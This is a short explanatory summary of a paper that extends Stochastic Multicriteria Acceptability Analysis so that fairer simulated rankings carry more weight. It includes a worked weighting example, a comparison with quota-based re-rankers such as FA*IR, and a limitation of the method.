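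Pelegrina and Pelissari (2026), in *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking*, give fairer simulated rankings more influence on the result. They measure fairness by the difference between the groups' chances of reaching the top k, by Yang and Stoyanovich's rKL, and by LinkedIn's NDKL. Suppose 40 of 100 simulated rankings put a woman in the top two. If each of those 40 counts double, they make up 80/140, or 57%, of the total weight instead of 40%. The method then combines the weighted results into one ranking, for example by sorting people by their average rank.

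In experiments on synthetic and real data, the method improved the representation of protected groups in the favourable positions. It favours weightings of the criteria that rank the groups more evenly, whereas FA\*IR and LinkedIn's re-ranker move people up by quota. An employer may find this approach easier to defend than a quota when the right weighting is uncertain. It can't help a group that does badly on every criterion, because no weighting would put its members near the top.
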